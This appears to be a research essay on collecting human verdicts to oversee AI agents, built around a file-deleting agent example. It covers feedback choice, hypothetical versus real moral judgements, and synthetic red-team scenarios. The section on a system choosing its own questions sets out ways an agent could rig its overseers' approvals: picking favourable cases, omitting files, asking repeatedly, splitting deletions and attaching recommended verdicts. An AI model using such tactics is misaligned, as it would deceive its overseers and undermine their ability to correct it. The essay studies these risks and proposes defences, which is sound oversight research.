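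OpenAI deliberately chose subjects on which reasonable people might differ, and it acknowledges that this choice shaped the feedback, so the 80% does not estimate how often the public would agree with the rules in everyday use. Participants also judged each chat in isolation. They could say whether one persuasive political message seemed acceptable, but not what would happen if millions of such messages were permitted.

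Participants also wrote down what a good reply to each prompt should do or avoid. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, into a scoring system. In one prompt, a manager thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The highly rated criteria included warning the manager about the legal risks and challenging the stereotype.

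In a follow-up, 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about three-quarters of pairs, and they predicted people's choices better when the gap between scores was larger. The criteria therefore carried over moderately well to new replies and new people.

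The criteria had less chance to carry over to new situations, because each set applied to only one prompt and the follow-up reused those prompts. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) took their prompts from an existing pool and chose which pairs of replies to have judged. They used GPT-4 as the judge because they considered human judgement impractical for so many experiments. A company with permission to use real chats could combine the two approaches by training one model on people's verdicts about invented prompts and another on the same number of verdicts about real ones, then having people compare the two models' replies in new conversations.

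## When the system being judged chooses the question

The file agent might benefit from its overseers' answers, whereas GPT-4 did not stand to benefit when it questioned people about stolen bread and email addresses. Suppose the agent's training rewards it for freeing up space, and its overseers' verdicts determine what it may delete. If it also picks the cases they see, it can influence what the company allows, even if every overseer answers sincerely and nobody changes their mind.

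The agent could ask about fifty batches like the old drafts and none like the lone contract. A reward model trained on those fifty approvals would probably learn that deletion is fine. The agent could also describe the 212 files accurately but leave out the contract, or keep asking until one overseer approves. If each overseer has a 30% chance of approving a doubtful deletion and the agent may ask up to five of them, it gets permission 83% of the time. Training that rewards whatever leads to approvals could produce these habits even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

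### Two questions and two rewards

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when a system that is still learning its goals has this kind of incentive. In its example, a child choosing a career treats either parent's answer as final. The child will earn 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". So the child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her took away a point, since 9 is more than 1.

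The same thing can happen when the answers are uncertain. Suppose the file agent gets a reward of 10 under a permissive deletion rule and 1 under a strict one, and the company chooses the rule based on the overseer's verdict on a single case. The overseer has a 90% chance of approving the deletion of old drafts and a 20% chance of approving the deletion of heavily revised ones. Asking about old drafts gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while asking about revised drafts gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Asking about old drafts therefore raises the agent's expected reward by 6.3, although the overseer's views are the same either way.

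Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A reward function, R, gives a score to everything that could happen. A history, h, is a complete record of what the system did and observed, and a policy, π, is its way of choosing actions. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the average reward function that the system will learn,

Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy. The sum runs over all histories and reward functions. In the deletion example, the permissive rule has a 90% chance under one policy and 20% under the other, so the process is riggable.

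Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires that facts outside the system's control determine the reward function, so the system's actions can only reveal those facts. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one tells the child what both think.

Some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss. It normally earns a reward if its side wins, but before the toss it can arrange to earn the reward if its side loses instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

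### Asking nothing, or asking for the record

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. An agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided them and took the money. Because it never asked them, it still treated banking and medicine as equally likely to be its goal, so it scored 4.9 points by its own estimate but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

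In another version, the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" but still walked over to hear it before taking the money. It lost points by making the walk.

With similar incentives, the file agent would avoid asking about lone contracts if it expected a refusal, and might keep asking about old drafts to get approvals on record. Overseers would find this hard to notice, since each of their verdicts could be correct.

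### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to have the system learn from the answers people would have given had it followed a default course. In an analogy from Armstrong and colleagues, a system told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on, writing in it achieves nothing. On the grid, where the default was to ask the mother, an agent trained this way went straight for whatever she would have recommended. The company's default could be a list of cases that people draw up before training.

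The incentive also disappears if whatever picks the questions gets no reward from the answers. ReQueST's search, for example, gets no reward when an overseer approves of the behaviour it shows them.

A better reward model would help too. If overseers would approve deleting old drafts under either rule, their approval is hardly evidence for the permissive one. A learner that weighs each answer properly can't expect to push its own beliefs in a chosen direction, because likely answers move them little and unlikely ones move them a lot the other way. But the reward model would have to account for everything the agent knew when it chose the question, which would be hard.

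Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Companies will want to correct mistakes as they find them, so they can probably reduce an AI system's incentive to rig the process but not eliminate it.

### Influence that nobody planned

A system can also change the people it learns from without planning to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. But a news recommender can become more accurate either by predicting readers better or by making them more predictable, and its developers usually want only the first.

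Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method doesn't teach the system to act on it. They showed that a developer can easily reveal one by accident. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately but gained a full point in the next round. Its training counted only the current round, so it normally learned not to cooperate. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward, because copies that had cooperated in earlier rounds scored better.

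In a simulated news service, the same addition made the recommender accurate sooner and made readers' interests drift further. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how much real readers change. But it suggests that even if the file agent's training ignores future approvals, the company could select for a version that asks convenient questions by keeping whichever one wins the most approvals.

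### Whether questions change people's answers

Li and colleagues checked their GATE experiment for this kind of influence. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after GPT-4 had questioned them with the share among people who had written their own descriptions, and they saw no shift.

This is mildly reassuring about five minutes with a questioner that has no stake in the answers. But the check compared different people, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. With 25 people in a group, a 50% share also has a margin of error of about 20 points. And the check couldn't have detected rigging through the choice of cases, because that works without changing anyone's views.

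Later experiments did find effects. The most relevant is probably the one in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), because it also examined what a program learned from people's choices. People learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, then compared pairs of routes. Some were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording made people's choices fit the points scored along each route slightly but significantly better, and the program learned a different reward function as a result. Each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with more randomness, another wording significantly shifted choices towards a standard the researchers hadn't been aiming for.

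Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted answers that their learning method could interpret correctly, and rewording the question helped. A system with a stake in the answers could use the same technique for its own benefit. Showing a calculated score beside each route had a stronger effect than changing the question, even though nobody told people to use the scores.

A model's suggested answer can influence overseers in a similar way. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators who saw a model's proposed labels shifted their own labels towards the model's, and one label became nearly five times as common. If the file agent attaches "recommended: approve" to a query, it is partly deciding the verdict itself.

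A model can influence people even when its instructions forbid it to take sides. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans write advice about real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city away from one's partner. Before writing about one of the dilemmas, most participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary. The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal goals, and away from duties and other people, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. By the next dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which course of action people recommended, so the study doesn't show whether the conversations changed those recommendations.

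The effects of deliberate steering may last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. On a nine-point scale, the average for acts they had rated leniently rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. For acts they had rated harshly, it fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts they had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed. The steering chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

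People rated the steering chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, and in Rahman and colleagues' study, opinions of the chatbot didn't predict whose priorities changed. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, even though participants were already sceptical of the summaries. So a company probably can't rely on overseers to report when a question has swayed them, and warning them to be sceptical may not help much.

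### Letting something else choose

The obvious safeguard is to have a separate model write the cases. Some evidence supports this even when the system has no incentive to cheat. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), by Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, three models each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three then translated them into English. Models tended to rank 0.09 to 0.24 of a place higher, out of three, on their own texts than on the others', even though an independent program scored the translations. When each model also graded the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a place, and every model ranked itself first.

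Xu and colleagues think the models had an advantage because they wrote in styles that suited them. Choosing more varied texts reduced the advantage but didn't remove it. *Silencer* (2025) also finds self-bias when models write test questions, and traces it to several causes that need separate remedies.

These results support keeping the writer of the cases, the system being judged and the judge separate. But no person gave verdicts in Xu and colleagues' main comparison, and the models weren't trying to win. A separate model also can't easily tell which cases are difficult for the file agent, so the company could let the agent suggest cases and have another program choose among them. The agent could still leave out the awkward ones.

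Another safeguard is for the company to set a rule in advance for choosing cases. Armstrong and colleagues' default course is such a rule, and it worked, but only on a grid of twelve squares. A rule such as "ask about whatever the agent is least sure of" is weaker than it looks, because the agent may be able to influence which cases are chosen by appearing more or less sure. Krueger and colleagues tried moving programs between copies of their environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in their simple tests but failed in the simulated news service.

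### Several wordings, and a folder to open

Overseers could also see each case in more than one wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) shows how this could expose unstable verdicts. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The average ratings differed by 17.7 points out of 100, although only one pair showed a significant difference. Only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more, so they may account for much of the average difference. The survey detected a framing effect but didn't test whether seeing both wordings together would have removed it.

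Asking a question in several wordings won't help if they all omit the same fact. Providing more information might, but the evidence is thin. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) includes data on students who chose between a safe option and a gamble. When students had opened at most one card of background information, describing the safe option as lives saved rather than lives lost changed how often they chose it by 19 percentage points. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students decided how many cards to open, so those who read more may have been more careful people.

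Encountered situations have an advantage because an overseer can look for what the system left out. If the file agent leaves the contract out of its summary of the old drafts, the overseer can open the folder and find it. In an invented case like the audit, the omitted details don't exist, so the overseer can only ask the system to make up more.

### Always judging some real cases

The company could also have overseers judge a random sample of the cases the agent encounters, whatever else the agent asks about. The agent can't keep unfavourable cases out of this sample, and the company can check whether its reward model predicts the overseers' verdicts. A few hundred random cases would probably expose a reward model that was wrong about 1% of everyday work, but would almost certainly miss one that was wrong only about situations like the audit.

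Zhu and Bento's digit experiment comes closest to testing this safeguard. Adding batches of random real images improved their classifier, but their program had nothing to gain from any particular label. The safeguard still needs to be tested on a system that would benefit from getting certain labels.

The sample should also consist of whole tasks as employees sent them, not individual log entries, because the agent's behaviour affects what goes into the log. If an agent splits one large deletion into forty small ones, each log entry looks harmless, and an overseer who draws one at random will probably approve it.

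## How verdicts on hypothetical cases compare with verdicts on real ones

Checking overseers' verdicts against a random sample of real cases makes sense only if people judge real cases better than invented ones, or at least differently. Psychologists and economists have studied whether they do for decades, though seldom with machines. Their findings can look contradictory because the studies compared different things. Some compared what people say they would do with what they actually do. Others compared people's opinions of someone else's act when it was imagined and when it was real, or asked the same person the same question on different days.

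The best-known results are about people's own choices. The file agent's overseer judges what the agent does, so those results may not carry over.

### Imaginary generosity

The largest gap comes from a Cambridge experiment reported in *What we say and what we do* (2012). FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people £20 each and told them that a stranger in another room was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. They could pay up to £1 per shock to weaken or cancel it, and at the end they could multiply what they had left by up to ten. On average they kept £12.52, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything.

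That is a difference of about two standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. People don't seem to expect it. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real.

Part of the gap may come from how the question was asked. The readers made one decision about the whole £20, while the others made 20 small decisions and kept about 63p each time, which may feel less greedy. An overseer might similarly refuse to let the file agent empty a drive, then approve the same deletions one folder at a time.

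FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more and more like the real one. People said they would keep more money after reading a longer description, and more still when they worked through the 20 decisions on a computer. The amount rose again when they also met the stranger and felt a sample shock. Their choices about imaginary money and shocks were then almost the same as those about real ones, so the short description probably misled people more because it left so much out than because it was imaginary. The researchers tested only 15 people on this last version, so they could have missed a moderate difference, but the added detail clearly closed most of the gap.

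### Five mice and five meals

Other experiments use versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which someone can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets put 192 students, one at a time, in front of two cages. Five mice in one cage would get a painful shock after 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. Another 83 students only read about the cages.

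In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford compare this with their earlier experiment, in which people could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead.

| Choice | When imagined | When real |
|---|---|---|
| Money kept, out of £20, while a stranger gets shocks | £1.53 | £12.52 |
| Redirected the shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
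| Redirected the loss of a meal from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| The same choice (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |

People were more willing to intervene than they expected in the mice case, and less willing in the meals case. A company therefore wouldn't know which way to adjust verdicts on imagined cases, so it can't correct them by a fixed amount.

Some of these "real" choices were also partly imaginary. No mouse received a shock, and on average the students thought it slightly more likely than not that none would. Bostyn and colleagues found the same pattern when they accounted for this scepticism, and most students reported feeling very uncomfortable. Colman and colleagues find this evidence unconvincing, and object to deceiving participants at all.

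When a model is trained on one overseer's verdicts, it matters more whether that person's answers to imaginary cases predict their answers to real ones. Bostyn and colleagues had the students rate the options in ten other imaginary dilemmas a week or two before they saw the cages. Their ratings of sacrificing one to save more didn't significantly predict who pressed the button. Plunkett and Greene (2019) pointed out that the students had also rated the option of doing nothing, and that a choice should depend on the difference between the two ratings. Using that difference, they found a weak link that could have been chance (p = 0.077). By their calculation, the data fit a real link and no link about equally well, so the experiment doesn't settle whether there is one.

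Two later studies did find a link. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose whether to give a real shock to two volunteers or to a third, and their answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. However, Bostyn, who worked on the study, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, went back to people who had answered trolley problems about imaginary deaths four or five years earlier and had 301 of them decide which other participants would lose a real $1 bonus. Those who had always minimised harm in the earlier problems were more likely to do so again, and those who had failed to prevent an avoidable larger loss were more likely to repeat that choice. The link was weaker for people who had actively made things worse, but it is fairly impressive that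 answers about imaginary deaths predicted anything about real dollars several years later. The stakes were small, but the participants knew their own bonus was safe, which puts them closer to an overseer than someone deciding whether to keep £20.

Plunkett and Greene also think that people expect the wrong thing from trolley problems, which they consider most useful for comparing cases. Most people say they would divert a tram towards one person but wouldn't push someone in front of it. The contrast reveals something about how they think, even if neither answer predicts what they would do in an emergency. A pair like the old drafts and the lone contract works the same way. The overseer's two verdicts show that the missing copy matters, even if the overseer would be more careless, or more cautious, about both in real work.

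However, this contrast in judgement may not appear in behaviour. Colman and colleagues describe another version of the experiment with the meals, in which significantly more people thought it permissible to save the five by clicking a switch than by dragging the one child's photo into the path of the threat. When people had to act, the researchers found no significant difference between the two methods.

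### Prices and votes

Economists call the gap between imagined and real choices hypothetical bias. They usually measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* pools 159 comparisons from 50 papers, in which the stated price averaged 3.2 times the real one. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of only 1.35 across 83 comparisons. The two results differ less than they seem to, because a few very large overstatements raise an average a lot but hardly move a median. In a typical comparison, people who said they would pay £13.50 paid about £10, but in a few comparisons the stated price was almost useless as a guide to the real one.

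*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* puts the overstatement at a factor of two across 87 studies and considers several remedies, including warning people about the bias before asking them and adjusting for how certain they are of their answers. A company could copy the second remedy by having overseers rate their confidence in each verdict.

The way people overstate what they would pay in hypothetical purchases probably isn't a good model for how overseers judge an agent. Agreeing to a price costs money only when the purchase is real, whereas an overseer usually pays nothing in either case. An overseer might tell the file agent to keep every old draft forever because someone else pays for storage, but that reason applies as much to real drafts in the log as to invented ones.

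Voting is a better comparison, and the agreement is much closer there. *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior*, a study of Swiss referendums, reports a correlation of 0.81 between voting intentions and votes in a pretest. The political scientist Jens Hainmueller and colleagues compared survey answers about imaginary immigrants with Swiss votes on whether to give real immigrants citizenship. *International climate adaptation assistance* cites a validation as showing that this kind of survey closely replicates the outcomes of popular votes.

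This is some of the best evidence in favour of invented cases. Survey respondents judged somebody else from a written description, much as an overseer judges a query, and the real voters also had written descriptions. Respondents were also familiar with the kind of choice they were making. But matching the outcome of a vote only shows agreement for the group as a whole. If some people are harsher on imaginary applicants and others are more lenient, the differences cancel out in a survey of thousands, but they would noticeably affect the verdicts at a company with three overseers.

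### Judging what somebody else does

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, came closest to testing what overseers do. They studied how people judge another person's decision, first in stories and then as someone actually made it.

In the study, 1,215 people read stories about a man called Peter who could save five people from a loss by shifting it to one. In one version the loss was death under a runaway train, and Peter was either a passenger or a passer-by. In others it was prize money on a game show, and Peter was either a contestant or a member of the audience. With the train, more people thought Peter should act if he was already involved than if he was only watching. The reverse was true when £200,000 of prize money was at stake.

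Gold and colleagues then staged the game show in a laboratory with real players and real money. When people said what the person with the button ought to do, their answers again followed the pattern for the train. When they rated how morally right the act was, whether that person was involved no longer affected their ratings.

So the same kind of decision drew different verdicts as a story and as an event. The effects in the stories were small, so chance may explain some of the switching. The more believable story was also the worse guide to verdicts on the real event. Readers rated the game shows as clearly more believable than the train, yet judgements of what the person should do in the real game looked more like judgements of the train. Believability also had almost no correlation with how right people thought the act was. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the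 study of moral judgment* similarly found that people's ratings of how realistic a dilemma was didn't predict their answers. These results are a reason for caution when developers ask for realism ratings of their test scenarios. Realism may still help, because *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* found that people spent longer on dilemmas taken from historical events and took them more seriously.

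The Covid-19 study also found that the same people were more willing to sacrifice one person for several when asked what they would do than when asked to judge the act, by about a third of a standard deviation. An overseer may therefore answer "Would you delete these files?" differently from "Was the agent right to delete these files?", even when both questions are about the same folder. A company that switches between the two wordings could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between invented and real cases.

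### The same kidney on a different day

An overseer who changes their mind about a case can't be right both times, unless something relevant has changed. The best evidence on such changes comes from researchers who want AI to help decide who gets a donated kidney, and so need to know what people think is fair.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should get the only kidney. The patients differed in things like the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. People attended up to ten sessions in two weeks and judged 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs recurred, with the patients and their details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

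In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, nearly everyone agreed about three of the six pairs, and individuals gave their usual answer to these more than 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they gave it about 87% of the time. If a company asked the same person about one of those pairs twice, it would get different answers roughly one time in five. Few of these changes can have been accidental, because people had to confirm each choice and almost never went back to change it. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs.

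*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people, who departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The figure for the public could be higher, because more than 1,400 people started the study, and the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions were probably more careful than the rest.

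Both teams found that people's answers were least stable on close calls. They assumed that each person scores each patient by adding up the patient's weighted features, and is more likely to choose the patient with the higher score. The chance of each choice follows the same formula that reward models use for pairs of clips, so when the scores are equal, a person's answers on two different days will differ half the time. They will differ 21% of the time with a gap of two points, and less than 4% of the time with a gap of four. Some wavering on close calls is therefore expected and doesn't mean that people are careless. It is a problem mainly for a program that looks for queries with a gap near zero.

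Rushing doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency either. When Boerstler and colleagues left out the fastest answers, people looked no more consistent. On one controversial pair, people took 9.1 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they departed from it. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower people were somewhat less consistent. A company could easily time each verdict and ask again about the slow ones.

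Whether to average the answers depends on why they changed. If the attempts were independent, someone who gives their usual answer 87% of the time would give it in at least two out of three attempts about 95% of the time. But if the person has thought about it and changed their mind, the latest answer should be used instead of an average. Keswani and colleagues saw signs of more than one process. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean they were getting tired or had worked out what they cared about. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. We can't tell from the choices alone which changes a person would stand by.

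Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual people's choices, and the models were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least consistent group than for the most consistent group. For the least consistent people, the models usually also became less accurate as time passed after training. A company that collects verdicts once and relies on them for a year should probably expect some decline, although the study lasted only about two weeks.

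Interviews by some of the same researchers suggest another reason for the changes. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked them why. Four wanted more information before deciding and said it might change their first answer. Someone who can't get that information has to make an assumption, and may make a different one next week. The audit has the same weakness, because an overseer who pictures a crooked finance director on Monday and a badly labelled supplier on Thursday will give different verdicts, and both may be sensible.

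All the patients were imaginary, so none of this shows that people are less consistent about invented cases than about real ones. Doctors with a real kidney to allocate might be just as inconsistent. In real cases, though, someone can look up the missing facts, which should remove the changes in verdict that come from guessing.

### Verdicts after the consequences

An overseer usually gives a verdict before anybody knows how things will turn out, so the verdict depends partly on a forecast, which the AI system may have influenced. For example, a file agent that calls a folder "redundant" makes deleting it seem more likely to turn out well. *RLHS* (2025) proposes having a separate model simulate the likely consequences and showing them to the person before they rate the system's answer. For the file agent, the overseer might read that three weeks after the deletion, an employee spent a day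 looking for one of the deleted drafts.

The method comes with a theoretical argument that this kind of hindsight generally reduces the mismatch between what people reward and what is good for them. This seems right if the simulation is accurate and the person doesn't see it until the system has finished trying to persuade them. But the simulated future is also an invented situation. If the simulation doesn't account for the company's auditors asking for old drafts every spring, the overseer will still wrongly approve the deletion, and with more confidence than before.

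Hindsight can also make a bad decision look good. Suppose the file agent deletes a folder without checking it, and there is a 10% chance that the folder holds the only copy of something important. An overseer who sees one simulated outcome will see a harmless one nine times out of ten and may approve of the agent's carelessness. Showing ten outcomes together would help, since they would probably include a bad one that the overseer could weigh against the rest.

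Real consequences can change people's choices as well. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, each person watched their chosen shocks being given to the volunteers and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Switching doesn't show that they thought their first choice was wrong, because by the second round somebody had already suffered. That made it a different situation, even though a written summary would have looked the same. A log entry for the file agent can also leave out history that matters, such as the fact that it deleted a team's drafts a week after losing the same team's spreadsheets.

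### When the real case is the worse guide

A verdict on an imagined case can differ from the verdict on a real one without being wrong. In FeldmanHall's experiment, people with real money in front of them let a stranger receive shocks so they could keep it. Their choices are a better forecast of what people do, but few companies would want to train an agent on them. Someone who reads about the shocks at a desk, with nothing to gain, may be a better judge of what is right.

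The psychologist George Loewenstein describes a gap between "cold" and "hot" states, in which calm people underestimate how much fear, pain or temptation will affect them. Colman and colleagues suggest this gap may explain the results with the shocks. Calm people therefore predict their own behaviour poorly, but this doesn't make them poor judges. If the finance director phones and wants the folder deleted today, an overseer may allow it and regret it by the evening. The same overseer could consider the audit as an invented case a month earlier, when refusing would have no consequences, and the company could hold the agent to that verdict.

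A verdict that makes an overseer look good isn't always honest, though. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may use imaginary dilemmas to show what good people they are. An overseer who knows that managers read the verdicts could do the same, refusing every doubtful deletion in hypothetical cases while expecting the agent to get on with the work.

Overseers also have to divide their attention when they judge real cases. Anthropic's paid testers let through most of the dangerous commands that appeared among ordinary prompts. Many of them would probably have refused the same command if asked about it separately, with a minute to think. The experiment didn't test this, but it does show that a verdict on a real case can be nearly worthless.

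### From choosing to overseeing

The largest gaps between hypothetical and real choices come from situations where people had something to gain, and an overseer usually has nothing to gain from what the agent does. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* points to a theory that people's intentions match their behaviour better when they risk little themselves. On that view, hypothetical and real judgments should match more closely for overseers than for people choosing whether to keep £20. The exceptions are cases like the audit, where the overseer has a boss to please, and cases where approving saves the overseer an hour's work.

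The results about detail seem more likely to apply to overseers, because an overseer who reads one paragraph has to imagine the rest, whoever is acting. The kidney studies also apply well, since their participants judged what should happen to strangers. Their results suggest that overseers would be very consistent about invented cases like the payroll joke, and would waver on close cases, whether invented or real.

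No study seems to have shown overseers the same act by an AI agent both as a hypothetical and as something that really happened. Google DeepMind's robot experiments came fairly close, because people judged generated videos and the researchers then ran the same tasks on real robots. But people judged whether the robot had succeeded, which is much easier than judging whether it should have tried.

A company could run a version of the missing experiment without deceiving anyone. Whenever the file agent asked to delete something, the company could send the request to three overseers. It would tell the first that their verdict decides what happens, and the other two that theirs is only for research and will have no effect. The third would also have no access to the folder. Comparing the first two groups would show how much real consequences matter, and comparing the second and third would show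 how much being able to look things up matters. If one group approved 80% of requests and another 90%, about 200 verdicts from each would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

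## Red-team tests and synthetic scenarios

If a company ran that experiment only on requests the file agent happens to make, it would have to wait too long for some of the most important ones. Suppose a situation like the audit arises once in 100,000 tasks and the agent does 1,000 tasks a week. It would come up about once every two years, and collecting 50 verdicts would take nearly a century. Waiting is also dangerous, because if the agent obeys a dishonest finance director, the company will find out only after the folder is gone.

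Developers therefore build such situations on purpose. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. For years, people mostly did this by typing awkward requests. Then, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022), one language model wrote questions for a chatbot and a classifier checked the replies, finding tens of thousands of offensive ones. Those tests covered what a chatbot would say, but testing what an agent would do over many steps also requires giving it something to act on.

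### Making a test

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) includes an example close to the file agent's job. A user asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space, and doesn't mention active projects or files without backups. Hardly anyone would want to lose those, so the behaviour to look for is checking before deleting.

A language model writes the situation as a short file, which lists the documents and apps involved, the actions the agent can take, some hidden rules and the criteria for passing. A second model simulates the device, using the file to work out the result of each action the agent tries and keeping track of what has changed. This second model can't see the pass criteria, and the agent can't see the criteria or the hidden rules. The test ends when the agent declares the task complete or has taken 50 steps. A third model reads the transcript and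 decides whether the agent met each criterion, such as checking the backups before the first deletion.

Other tests also simulate the person giving the instructions. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model, called the auditor, plays both the user and the tools. It can return to an earlier point and try another approach if the agent refuses or suspects a test. Retrying makes failures easier to find but harder to count, since one scenario may contain several attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a modified version of Petri. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports some results in three ways: on the last attempt, on any attempt, and as an average over all attempts.

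People now do rather little of this work. For Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests, a person revised each generated scenario. Two experts then had to agree that an agent could discover the hidden requirement, that ordinary users would share it, and that the pass criteria were objective. People also checked a sample of the final grades. Models ran the tests and graded the rest.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also selected scenarios for difficulty. During drafting, a model kept altering each scenario until the model attempting it failed or the tries ran out. The final set contains only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The best of 16 models met all the criteria in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. This score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often agents mishandle what people ask them to do.

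### Cases that could not occur

An invented test can be flawed because it describes a situation that could never happen. Petrova and Burden (2026) checked for this in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They assembled 904 scenarios to test 37 kinds of behaviour, such as whether a model abandons a sound criticism when the user claims to be an expert. Models generated some scenarios, and people wrote others from documented incidents. A hundred people with specialist knowledge of AI then rated how realistic 100 of the scenarios were on a scale from 1 to 5, with five raters for each.

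Plausibility, meaning how likely the scenario was in real use, got the lowest average, 3.86, and naturalness got 3.91. Petrova and Burden report an overall realism score of 4.10, but this also averages in how clear the user's intention was, how important the case was and how well it tested the intended behaviour, and a far-fetched scenario could score well on all three.

Petrova and Burden explain that edge cases naturally score lower on plausibility. These include deliberate attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, which are meant to find its limits, not to represent typical use. A company that discarded every scenario with a low score could therefore lose the tests it needs most. A low score may mean either that a situation is rare or that it is impossible, so for the audit, it would be better to ask raters separately whether the situation could happen and how often they would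 expect it to.

It is also hard to know whether 3.86 is low without ratings of real conversations for comparison. Raters might not find a real request like "clear out q3 pls" very natural either.

Even when a situation is possible, a simulated person may behave in ways that few real people would. Bean and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real people in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or any source they preferred. When the models behind the chatbots were given the descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without them.

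Bean and colleagues then had language models play the patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition about 61% of the time, so a developer who tested only with them would have seen little more than half of the drop. Real people often left out important symptoms and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. The medical problems were invented for both groups, so the difference came from the users.

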